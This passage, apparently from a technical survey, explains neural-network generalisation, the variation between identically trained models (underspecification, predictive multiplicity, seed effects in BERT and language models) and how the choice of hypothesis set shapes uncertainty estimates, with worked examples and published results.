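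In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang turn this construction into a theorem about a learner that picks uniformly at random among all parameter settings that fit the data within a tolerance. Let the network have width $W$ and depth $D$, and suppose that a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ closely matches the true function. With $n$ noise-free examples, the share of inputs on which the random fit misses by more than the tolerance is, with high probability, at most of order

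$$\frac{wdWD}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For $w=5$, $d=2$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, the numerator is 100,000, while the network has about nine million parameters. The random learner can therefore generalise from far fewer examples than it has parameters, if the constants are not too large.

If a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is corrupted, the guarantee weakens to a bound of roughly $W\varepsilon$. For a network of width 1,000, this bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong. Nobody could run such a learner in practice, but the result shows that an architecture can favour good fits independently of the optimiser.

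### Training compared with Bayesian sampling

Real networks come from optimisers, so the next question is whether an optimiser selects functions in the same proportions as random parameters would. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that random parameters realise $f$. Keeping only the draws that fit a noise-free training set $S$ gives the Bayesian posterior

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

for every function that fits, where $P(S)$ is the total probability of those functions. The data eliminate the other functions and leave the relative weights of the survivors unchanged, so a preference for simple functions carries over.

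Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared this posterior with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. They repeated the training a million times and recorded how each network labelled 100 test images. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that matches random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

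Of the about $1.3\times10^{30}$ ways to label the 100 images, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling. Labellings found by both methods made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The correlation also held for other optimisers, architectures and data sets, with small differences that depended on the optimiser and its settings.

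Part of this agreement is less surprising than it looks. Mingard and colleagues found that networks misclassify some images much more often than others, and that errors on different images are nearly independent. If only five of the 100 images are hard to classify, only 32 labellings are likely, and any two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will largely agree. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment did not compare the methods on inputs outside the support.

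### Guessing until a network fits

A more direct test uses no optimiser. In *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew every parameter at random between $-1$ and 1, checked whether the network fitted the training data, and tried again if it did not. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, and training sets of two to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet can fit such a set perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the networks found by random sampling did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that the fits that generalise well occupy a much larger volume of parameter space than the bad ones.

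Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights, and acknowledged that SGD would otherwise do much better.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between SGD and guessing to a poor starting point for SGD. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, with initial weights between $-1$ and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny once the labels are right. Training then almost stops, with the boundary between the classes still close to the examples. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, which is less than a quarter of the errors that guessing made. The smaller weights did not improve guessing, because rescaling a layer of this network changes the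 size of the outputs but not which output is largest.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network. Extra width improved the networks trained with SGD but left the guessed ones mostly unchanged, which suggests that the improvement comes from the optimiser. Extra depth made both worse, which suggests that the architecture is responsible.

Guessing is infeasible on larger training sets. A random labelling of 32 images in two classes is right about once in four billion tries, and real networks improve on these odds only somewhat. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used a simulation technique from physics on larger data sets, and found that in many cases typical fits did at least as well as trained networks.

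Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights are all either $-1$ or 1, so there are finitely many networks. To estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and avoided combinations it had already visited often. The estimate comes from how strongly the walk must avoid each combination to visit them all equally often. For a network with 75,958 parameters, the table compares the most common test accuracy among perfect fits with the average accuracy after gradient descent, in percent. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

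| Training images | MNIST: random fit | MNIST: gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST: random fit | Fashion-MNIST: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap narrows as data are added, and it generally narrowed in two other architectures too. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data are added. The MNIST error rates support this less clearly. With 30 images, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Training sets of 600 images and two-valued weights are also far from ordinary practice.

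Which working optimiser is used seems to matter less than whether the network is optimised or its parameters are guessed. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods on one image network, and with all 13 the network generalised far better than a linear model. This is consistent with the architecture having a strong influence, but the optimisers could also share a bias.

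### Bad fits that SGD can reach

SGD can reach bad fits from some starting points. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made several copies of each training image, blanked out some of the pixels and gave every copy a random label. They trained networks on these copies and then on the original images with the true labels.

The image classifier ResNet18 reached a test accuracy of 84.8% on CIFAR10 when trained with plain SGD from a random start. When it was trained on random labels first, it reached only 56.0%, although both networks fitted all the true training labels. The second network's weights changed less during training on the true labels, by about 0.2 times their final size, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. Like gradient descent on the quadratic, SGD settled on a fit close to where it began.

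Regularisation removed most of the accuracy loss caused by the bad starting point. With random crops and flips of the images and a penalty on large weights, test accuracy was 94.7% from a random start and 94.2% from the bad one. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation had received too little credit. However, their bad starting point is artificial, and plain SGD from a random start still did far better than chance, so the experiment leaves a large role for the architecture and ordinary initialisation.

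### The effective hypothesis set

The effective hypothesis set is the set of functions that training would return in practice. It depends on the architecture, initialisation, optimiser, regularisation and stopping rule. Both of Liu and colleagues' ResNet18 fits are in the architecture's hypothesis set, but with plain SGD, the one with 56.0% accuracy is in the effective set only if training starts from the bad initialisation.

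Functions in the effective set also differ greatly in probability, so a list that leaves out their probabilities would be misleading. Nobody could complete such a list either, because a function that training returns with probability one in a million has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million runs.

For guessing, there is a way to estimate the set's size. Let $p$ be the probability that random parameters realise the true function. Guessing stops at the latest when it hits that function, so it takes at most $1/p$ tries on average. Pakman and colleagues describe this as choosing from an effective class of about $1/p$ functions. Classical theory for finite classes then gives an error of order

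$$\frac{\ln(1/p)}{n}$$

after $n$ noise-free examples. The number of parameters does not appear. In the network with seven yes-or-no inputs, a function with a probability of 1% would have an error of about 7% after 64 examples. For a function with a probability of $10^{-38}$ the formula gives more than 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

### When a preference for simplicity misleads

That calculation fits what Valle Pérez and colleagues observed when they trained the network on different target functions. The error on new inputs rose with the complexity of the target, and the network generalised poorly when the target was random. A preference for simple functions helps only if the true function is simple by the same measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several measures of complexity, which correlated but differed in which regularities they captured, and left open which one best captures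 regularity in real data.

Recent work supports the link between simplicity and generalisation for structured data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) pushed networks into a "chaotic" regime, where random parameters favour simple functions less strongly, and Pakman and colleagues report that the networks then generalised worse. Pakman and colleagues also consider simplicity a better explanation than volume, because whether a fit generalises well depends on the true function as well as the training set. Saying that good fits occupy a large volume therefore restates the success without explaining it.

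A function that occupies a large volume is not necessarily the best one available either. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) examined networks trained on a data set plus additional correctly labelled examples. These networks also fit the original set, so they are among its possible solutions. Training on the original set alone never finds them, which the paper attributes to the small volume they occupy.

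The simplest function that fits may also rely on the wrong feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of a classifier that recognises cars by the highway in the background. If nearly every car in the training photographs is on a highway, and highways are easier to detect than cars, a preference for simple functions favours relying on the background. Held-out photographs from the same source would not expose the mistake, because the cars in them are on highways too.

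## How far identically trained networks differ

Retraining a network with a new random seed draws another function from its effective hypothesis set. If the data and the training procedure determined the function, every run would return the same one. D'Amour and colleagues tested this in their study of underspecification by repeatedly training networks close to those in practical use.

### Fifty image classifiers

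They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, 30 times on ImageNet, starting from the same weights each time. They tested all the networks on altered copies of the ImageNet validation images and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

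| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet, changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet, changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of identically trained ResNet-50 networks varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. Independent errors on 50,000 test images would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, so chance cannot explain the observed standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the unaltered images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

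Predictions on individual images varied far more than the averages. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. Runs of BiT, a larger pretrained network, disagreed less, on 6% and 25%. ObjectNet covers only 113 of the ImageNet classes, and these are harder than average. On ImageNet images from those classes alone, ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 24.5% and BiT runs on 9.4%, so the estimated effect of ObjectNet's new settings is smaller when the classes are matched, but still large.

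The 0.2-point spread on ObjectNet is small but hard to explain by chance. D'Amour and colleagues compared it with the spread expected if the errors were distributed among the networks at random. A spread as large as the observed one would then be very unlikely, with a p-value of 0.002 for ResNet-50 and a lower one for BiT. On ImageNet, the same test gave p-values of 0.203 and 0.474, so the differences there could easily be luck.

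Variation between runs also helps diagnose why networks fail outside their training domain. One common explanation is that the training data favour a misleading feature. If so, identically trained networks should all make the same mistake. If they make different mistakes, the data did not determine which solution they learned. But agreement between runs does not show that they are right, because they will also agree if they all recognise cars by the highway behind them.

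### Medical networks

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because the fifth type supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference was still significant in a test that allowed for this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) on each camera type used in training, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

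The evidence from a network that classifies skin conditions is weaker. Accuracy on one skin type varied more between copies of the network than random groupings of the images would suggest (p = 0.03). The p-values for the other three skin types tested were 0.29, 0.42 and 0.54. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time.

In a third case, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three architectures. They shifted the recorded times of day in the test data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Predictions got worse, much more for some networks than for others. The changes also pushed many risk scores across the warning threshold, and in two networks that differed only in their seed, this mostly happened for different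 patients or at different times. A network trained without the time of day did equally well on ordinary held-out data, so the others did not need to rely on it for the training task.

### The same effect in simpler models

The first of D'Amour and colleagues' simple examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

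$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}.$$

Early case counts determine only the growth rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the infectious period. For instance, $\beta=0.3$ per day with $D=10$ days and $\beta=0.7$ per day with $D=2$ days both give growth of 0.2 per day. About 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. The fitted values of $\beta$ and $D$ depend on where the optimiser starts.

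In genetic prediction, many variants occur together so regularly that a linear model can use any one of them in place of the others. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants. The models performed about equally well on new British participants in a large medical database, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

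The third example is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights $W$ stay at their random initial values. Training adjusts only the output weights $\theta$ in

$$f_W(x)=\theta\cdot\sigma(Wx),$$

and selects the exact fit with the smallest norm. D'Amour and colleagues analysed the limit in which the numbers of inputs, neurons and examples all grow in proportion. Two independent draws of $W$ then lead to the same error on new data from the training distribution, but the two functions are nearly as different as this error allows. For any one draw $W_0$, there is a small fixed shift of the inputs that roughly triples the error of $f_{W_0}$ and barely affects a network with another draw. Nature would not normally aim a shift at one particular network. The result does show that equal held-out error is compatible with different weaknesses, and that random choices in training decide which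 weakness a network has.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an extreme case in language processing. They fine-tuned BERT, an early Transformer language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and only the initial weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples varied.

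Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentence pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. McCoy and colleagues then used pairs designed to defeat the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps of subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies.

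Five of the test's six main categories gave reasonably consistent results. The large variation occurred in the sixth, where the shortcut fails because the words are rearranged. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that a flexible network is equally likely to reach.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five versions of a larger BERT, each pretrained from a different seed and fine-tuned 20 times. Some pretrained versions led to systematically better results on the difficult pairs, though scores on ordinary pairs stayed within about one point of each other. On a different task, rating how similar two sentences are, the networks also differed in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 networks and was largely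 unrelated to their accuracy.

### How much of the variation is noise

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that the small differences in ordinary test accuracy come mostly from the limited size of the test set. Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, with 64 passes through the data in each run. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

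Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves to test whether some random seeds produce better networks. The best quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. Training many times and keeping the run with the best test score would therefore yield a network barely better than average.

The reason is that errors on different images are nearly independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% another. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the runs misclassifies image $i$, independent errors on $n$ images give the test accuracy a variance of

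$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in quality between the runs. Subtracting the variances gives $\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}\approx0.03$ points, which estimates how much the runs would differ on unlimited test images.

This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues, whose test found no variation in accuracy on ImageNet beyond what random errors could explain. Both studies found more variation on shifted data. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the genuine standard deviation in accuracy at 0.034 percentage points for ImageNet, 0.179 for ObjectNet and 0.257 for a collection of sketches. With that much variation on sketches, about 50 runs would typically include two whose accuracy differs by more than a point.

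When training is unstable, noise does not explain the variation between runs. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation excluding noise was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) attributes this kind of instability partly to failed optimisation and partly to differences in how well successful runs generalise.

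### Stable averages, unstable predictions

Accuracy can be nearly the same from run to run even when individual predictions vary. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in two classes, and every run classifies 9,000 of them correctly and in effect tosses a coin for each of the other 1,000. The average accuracy is 95%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points across runs, but two runs disagree on about 500 images, or 5%. With a million images in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.016 points, but the disagreement stays at 5%.

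Jordan's networks behaved similarly. After 128 passes through the training data, two runs disagreed on 5.19% of the test images on average. The noise interpretation therefore applies to the average accuracy. It does not reduce the disagreement on individual images, and a larger test set would not remove that disagreement.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 doubtful images depend on the same feature. Half the runs use this feature and classify all 1,000 correctly, and the other half misclassify them all. Accuracy is then either 100% or 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average disagreement between two runs is still 5%, because half of all pairs disagree on 1,000 images and the rest on none. How much accuracy varies between runs therefore depends on whether errors occur together.

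In a test made only of subject-object swaps, all the inputs depend on the same feature, so errors do occur together. This may explain much of the larger variation under distribution shift, though Jordan describes the cause as unknown. Jordan also cites an analysis of logistic regression by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), in which predictions depend more on the initial weights when inputs lie outside the support of the training data. Likewise, when gradient descent fits the quadratic, the starting weights affect the prediction at 2 but not the fit at 0 and 1.

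A tiny change to the initial weights can lead training to a different function. Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and left everything else the same. The resulting network's predictions differed from the original's on 5.14% of the test images, almost as many as with a new seed. Fixing the seed can make a result reproducible, but it gives no reason to trust the resulting function more than those other seeds would produce.

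### Whether the runs are one function in disguise

Because of symmetries, a large distance between two networks' weights is only weak evidence that their functions differ. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) therefore compared both weights and predictions. Separately trained networks had almost perpendicular weight vectors, which symmetries alone could explain, but their predictions also differed.

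Networks around one trained solution were much more alike than networks from separate runs, even when their weights were far apart. Fort and colleagues saved copies of a network at different stages of one run and also sampled new weights around the final ones. For CIFAR-10 networks, they measured how far the predicted probabilities diverged on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The divergence was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for copies from a single run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the sampled weights.

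One possible objection comes from mode connectivity. If two trained networks are joined by a straight line in parameter space, the loss usually rises steeply in the middle. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, accordingly describes separate runs as lying in different modes with high-loss barriers between them. But earlier work had found curved paths between trained networks along which the loss stays low. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, use the curve

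$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2w_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2w_B,\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

which starts at the parameters $w_A$ of one network and ends at the parameters $w_B$ of the other. Training chooses the bend $\theta$ to keep the loss low along the way.

For example, the network $f_w(x)=w_2w_1x$ computes $4x$ with weights $(1,4)$ and with $(4,1)$. Halfway along the straight line between them, at $(2.5,2.5)$, it computes $6.25x$. With $\theta=(1.5,1.5)$, the curve passes through $(2,2)$, and the product of the weights stays between 3.9 and 4 along the whole curve. In this case, both ends of the path compute the same function.

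Networks joined by a path of low loss need not make the same predictions. Among the quadratics through two points, raising the quadratic coefficient $w_2$ from 0 to 1 turns the straight line into the parabola. The loss stays at zero throughout, but the prediction at $x=2$ moves from 2 to 4. Fort and colleagues found that predictions also changed along a low-loss path between two training runs of a network, although accuracy stayed nearly constant.

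Aligning the neurons does not make the predictions equal either. Alignment reorders the hidden neurons of one network so that they match those of another as closely as possible. Take two networks that fit the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$:

$$A(x)=\operatorname{relu}(x)+\operatorname{relu}(x-1),\qquad B(x)=3\operatorname{relu}(x-1)+\operatorname{relu}(x).$$

The two networks have their neurons in opposite orders. Averaging the weights position by position gives two neurons that both switch on at 0.5, so the averaged network computes $3\operatorname{relu}(x-0.5)$. It predicts 1.5 at $x=1$ and no longer fits the data. Swapping $B$'s neurons first gives the average $\operatorname{relu}(x)+2\operatorname{relu}(x-1)$, which fits perfectly, as does every other network on the straight line between the two.

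The barrier has disappeared, but $A$ still predicts 3 at $x=2$ and $B$ still predicts 5, because reordering leaves each function unchanged.

### Language models from different seeds

Pretraining a language model is expensive, so few groups have repeated it many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) includes ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs of each size used the same training text but different initial weights and data orders. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss.

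The individual answers were much less stable. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5. On questions with four options, if the models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to

$$0.25+0.5\times0.75=62.5\%$$

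of the questions. They would therefore differ on more than a third of them despite having similar scores. Training longer did not help, as agreement stayed near this level from about a tenth of the way through training. Models this small are poor at many of the questions, so the figure probably overstates the disagreement between stronger models.

There is some evidence that larger models agree more across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) tracked the token predictions of models with different seeds through training. The predictions moved apart early in training and later came closer together again only in the larger models.

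The seed can also affect whether a model acquires an ability at all. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models of the same size but different seeds often split into two groups on a task, with some solving it reliably and others failing completely. The share that succeeds rises with model size. The study followed the PolyPythias runs and found that such abilities appear abruptly during training, when a model learns which earlier tokens to attend to for the task.

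*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes that abilities compete for the limited capacity of smaller models, and that initial weights and data order influence which ones a model learns. If so, a smooth rise in average performance with size can come from a growing share of successful runs rather than steady improvement in each run. The seed should matter most near the size at which an ability first appears, so a larger model may learn the older abilities with any seed while newer ones still depend on the seed.

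These results don't establish how much today's largest models would change if their developers retrained them. The biggest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues list has ten models with 7 billion parameters each, and their intermediate versions are not public.

### Predictive multiplicity

Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions for the same case. To judge how large the conflict is, it helps to know how often two models of the same accuracy would disagree if their predictions were otherwise unrelated. For accuracy $a$ and $C$ classes, Fort and colleagues' calculation gives

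$$2a(1-a)+(1-a)^2\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

The first term covers cases where exactly one model is right, and the second covers cases where the models give different wrong answers. The table compares this value with the measured disagreement, both in percent.

| Networks and test inputs | Average error | Measured disagreement | Disagreement if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary sentence pairs | 16 | 7 | 28 |
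| BiT, ImageNet | 14 | 6 | 26 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24 | 16 | 42 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48 | 25 | 73 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74 | 51 | 93 |

Separate runs share many of their mistakes. They are closer to unrelated on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, so lower accuracy only partly explains the extra disagreement on ObjectNet.

In every row the disagreement is well below the error. Jordan proves that the two would be equal if the runs as a group were calibrated, meaning, for example, that of the images that 30% of runs call a cat, 30% are cats. A second run's label would then match the first run's as often as the true label does. This nearly holds for Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, but in the table the runs agree too often on wrong answers. Agreement between two runs is therefore weaker evidence of a correct prediction than it may appear, which matters when people use ensembles to estimate uncertainty.

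Comparing only two runs understates how many cases depend on the seed. Among McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT copies, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the ordinary sentence pairs on average. But of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 copies were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526. On the remaining 2,763, or 28%, some copies were right and others were wrong.

Networks that make the same prediction may base it on different features. Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial data sets, changing only the initial weights, and calculated which features most influenced each prediction. These explanations often conflicted between networks with similar accuracy. A rejected loan applicant who asks what to change could therefore receive different advice depending on which network the lender used.

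The seed is only one of many arbitrary choices in training. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying the architecture, the optimiser and its settings would reveal much more disagreement. In a study of 85,432 patients with prostate cancer, for example, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*) trained a neural network and a model made of decision trees on the same records to predict survival ten years after treatment. Clinicians expect survival to fall, or at least not to rise, as the stage of the cancer increases, all else being equal. Both models violated this expectation, and their curves relating stage to survival had very different shapes.

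## How uncertainty depends on the hypothesis set

Choosing between a neural network and decision trees, as in the prostate cancer study, means choosing a hypothesis set. This choice affects both the prediction and its uncertainty, even when the data stay the same. The effect is easiest to see in a method that uses no probabilities.

### Keeping every function that fits

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe version space learning, an idealised method that rests on three assumptions. The input fully determines the outcome, the training labels contain no errors, and the hypothesis set $H$ contains the true function. A candidate that gets even one training example wrong cannot then be the true function, so the learner discards it. The survivors form the version space

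$$V(H,D)=\{h\in H:\ h(x_i)=y_i\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

For a new input $x$, the learner reports the set of all their predictions,

$$Y_H(x)=\{h(x):\ h\in V(H,D)\}.$$

If this set has one member, the data and the hypothesis set together determine the prediction. If it has more than one, all of the uncertainty is epistemic, because the assumptions rule out randomness in the outcome.

The quadratics through $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ predict $2+2w_2$ at $x=2$. If $H$ contains only straight lines, the learner reports exactly 2. If $H$ contains the quadratics with $w_2$ between $-1$ and 1, it reports every number from 0 to 4, and if $H$ contains all quadratics, it reports every real number. If $H$ contains only constants, no function fits both points, and the empty set means that one of the assumptions was wrong.

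Enlarging the hypothesis set can never shrink the set of predictions. Suppose that every function in $H$ also belongs to a larger set $H'$. Whether a function fits the data depends only on the function and the data, so every survivor in $H$ also survives in $H'$, and its prediction appears in both reports:

$$H\subseteq H'\ \Rightarrow\ V(H,D)\subseteq V(H',D)\ \Rightarrow\ Y_H(x)\subseteq Y_{H'}(x).$$

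Enlarging the hypothesis set can increase predictive uncertainty, though not at the training inputs, where it stays the same. More data can reduce the uncertainty, because each new example can only remove candidates.

The proof still works if functions are allowed a fixed amount of training error, but not if the allowance is measured from the lowest error in the set, as it is in the Rashomon sets described earlier. For example, suppose we fit the points $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$ and keep only the functions with the lowest squared error. The best straight line is $2x-\tfrac13$, which predicts about 5.67 at $x=3$, and the best quadratic is $x^2$, which predicts 9. Enlarging the hypothesis set from lines to quadratics therefore replaces the first prediction with the second, because the line no longer has the lowest error.

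Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a classification example in which each hypothesis is a rectangle that labels the points inside it positive and the points outside it negative. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all rectangles that fit the data agree on the labels of two of three new points. If the rectangles may also be tilted, they disagree on all three.

Suppose $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$ are positive and $(5,1)$ is negative. Any upright rectangle around the two positive points contains $(1,3)$, so $(1,3)$ must be positive. An upright rectangle that also reached $(6,2)$ would contain $(5,1)$, so $(6,2)$ must be negative. Neither label is certain if the hypothesis set also includes tilted rectangles. A narrow tilted rectangle along the diagonal can contain both positive points and leave out $(1,3)$. Another, with one side along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(6,2)$, can contain both positive points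 and $(6,2)$ but leave out $(5,1)$.

The other example compares straight and quadratic boundaries between two classes. Every straight boundary that fits the training data puts a particular new point on the positive side, while the quadratic boundaries that fit disagree about it. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reuse this example and note that the linear classifier is fairly certain despite having no training data near the point. Its certainty comes from the assumption that the boundary is straight.

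Version space learning gives a correct but useless answer for an overparameterised network. A ReLU network with enough spare units can add a bump at any new input, so networks consistent with the data can predict any number there. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that data determine a prediction only relative to a hypothesis set, and that no uncertainty estimate added to a finished network can make up for a set without clear limits. The second claim is stronger than the version space argument supports. Disagreement within an ensemble carries information about the effective hypothesis set, even though nobody has written that set down.

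### Why variance breaks the rule

Variance does not have to grow with the hypothesis set. Two equally weighted candidates that predict 2 and 4 have a variance of 1. If a third candidate predicts 3 and all three get equal weight, the variance is

$$\tfrac13\big[(2-3)^2+(3-3)^2+(4-3)^2\big]=\tfrac23.$$

The predictions still run from 2 to 4, but the epistemic term of the variance decomposition has fallen by a third.

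In general, let $n$ equally weighted predictions have variance $V$, and add one at distance $d$ from their mean. The new variance is

$$\frac{nV}{n+1}+\frac{nd^2}{(n+1)^2},$$

which is smaller than $V$ whenever $d^2<(n+1)V/n$. In the example, any third prediction between about 1.78 and 4.22 lowers the variance. A prediction of 4.2 lowers it to 0.99 while making the range wider.

Mutual information can fall in the same way. Suppose two equally weighted candidates describe a coin, one giving heads a probability of 1 and the other giving tails a probability of 1. The mutual information between candidate and outcome is one bit. Adding a third candidate with the same weight that gives each side a probability of one half lowers it to two thirds of a bit. The remaining third of a bit moves to the aleatoric term, although nobody has learned anything about the coin.

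Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute the difference to the fact that probabilities must sum to one. Adding a candidate to a set need not make the others less plausible, but a distribution can give weight to a new candidate only by taking it from the old ones. They also point out that averaging can hide ignorance completely. The forecast probability of heads is one half for a coin known to be fair, and the averaged forecast is also one half for a coin whose bias could be anything, with every value equally credible. The set of candidate probabilities distinguishes the two cases, since it contains only one half for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the other.

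The range of predictions over a set has the opposite weakness, because a single outlying function can widen it arbitrarily, even if thousands of other candidates agree. Variance accounts for that agreement, but it is only as reliable as the weights assigned to the candidates.

### Which function is best, and whether the set is right

Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor of the outcome from the input, $h^*$ the best function in the hypothesis set and $\hat h$ the function that training returns. The error of $\hat h$ has two parts:

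$$f^*(x)-\hat h(x)=\big[f^*(x)-h^*(x)\big]+\big[h^*(x)-\hat h(x)\big].$$

Hüllermeier and Waegeman call uncertainty about the gap between $h^*$ and $\hat h$ *approximation uncertainty*, which comes from not knowing which member of the set is best. They call uncertainty about the gap between $f^*$ and $h^*$ *model uncertainty*, which comes from not knowing whether the set is right. Because statisticians use "approximation error" for the gap between $f^*$ and $h^*$, the names are easy to confuse, so Gruber and colleagues prefer "estimation uncertainty" for the first kind.

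A hypothesis set that is too small can lead to confident but wrong predictions. Suppose the true function is $x^2$, without noise, and $H$ contains only straight lines. Given $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, version space learning predicts exactly 2 at $x=2$, where the true value is 4. A third data point, such as $(0.5,0.25)$, would reveal the mistake by eliminating every line.

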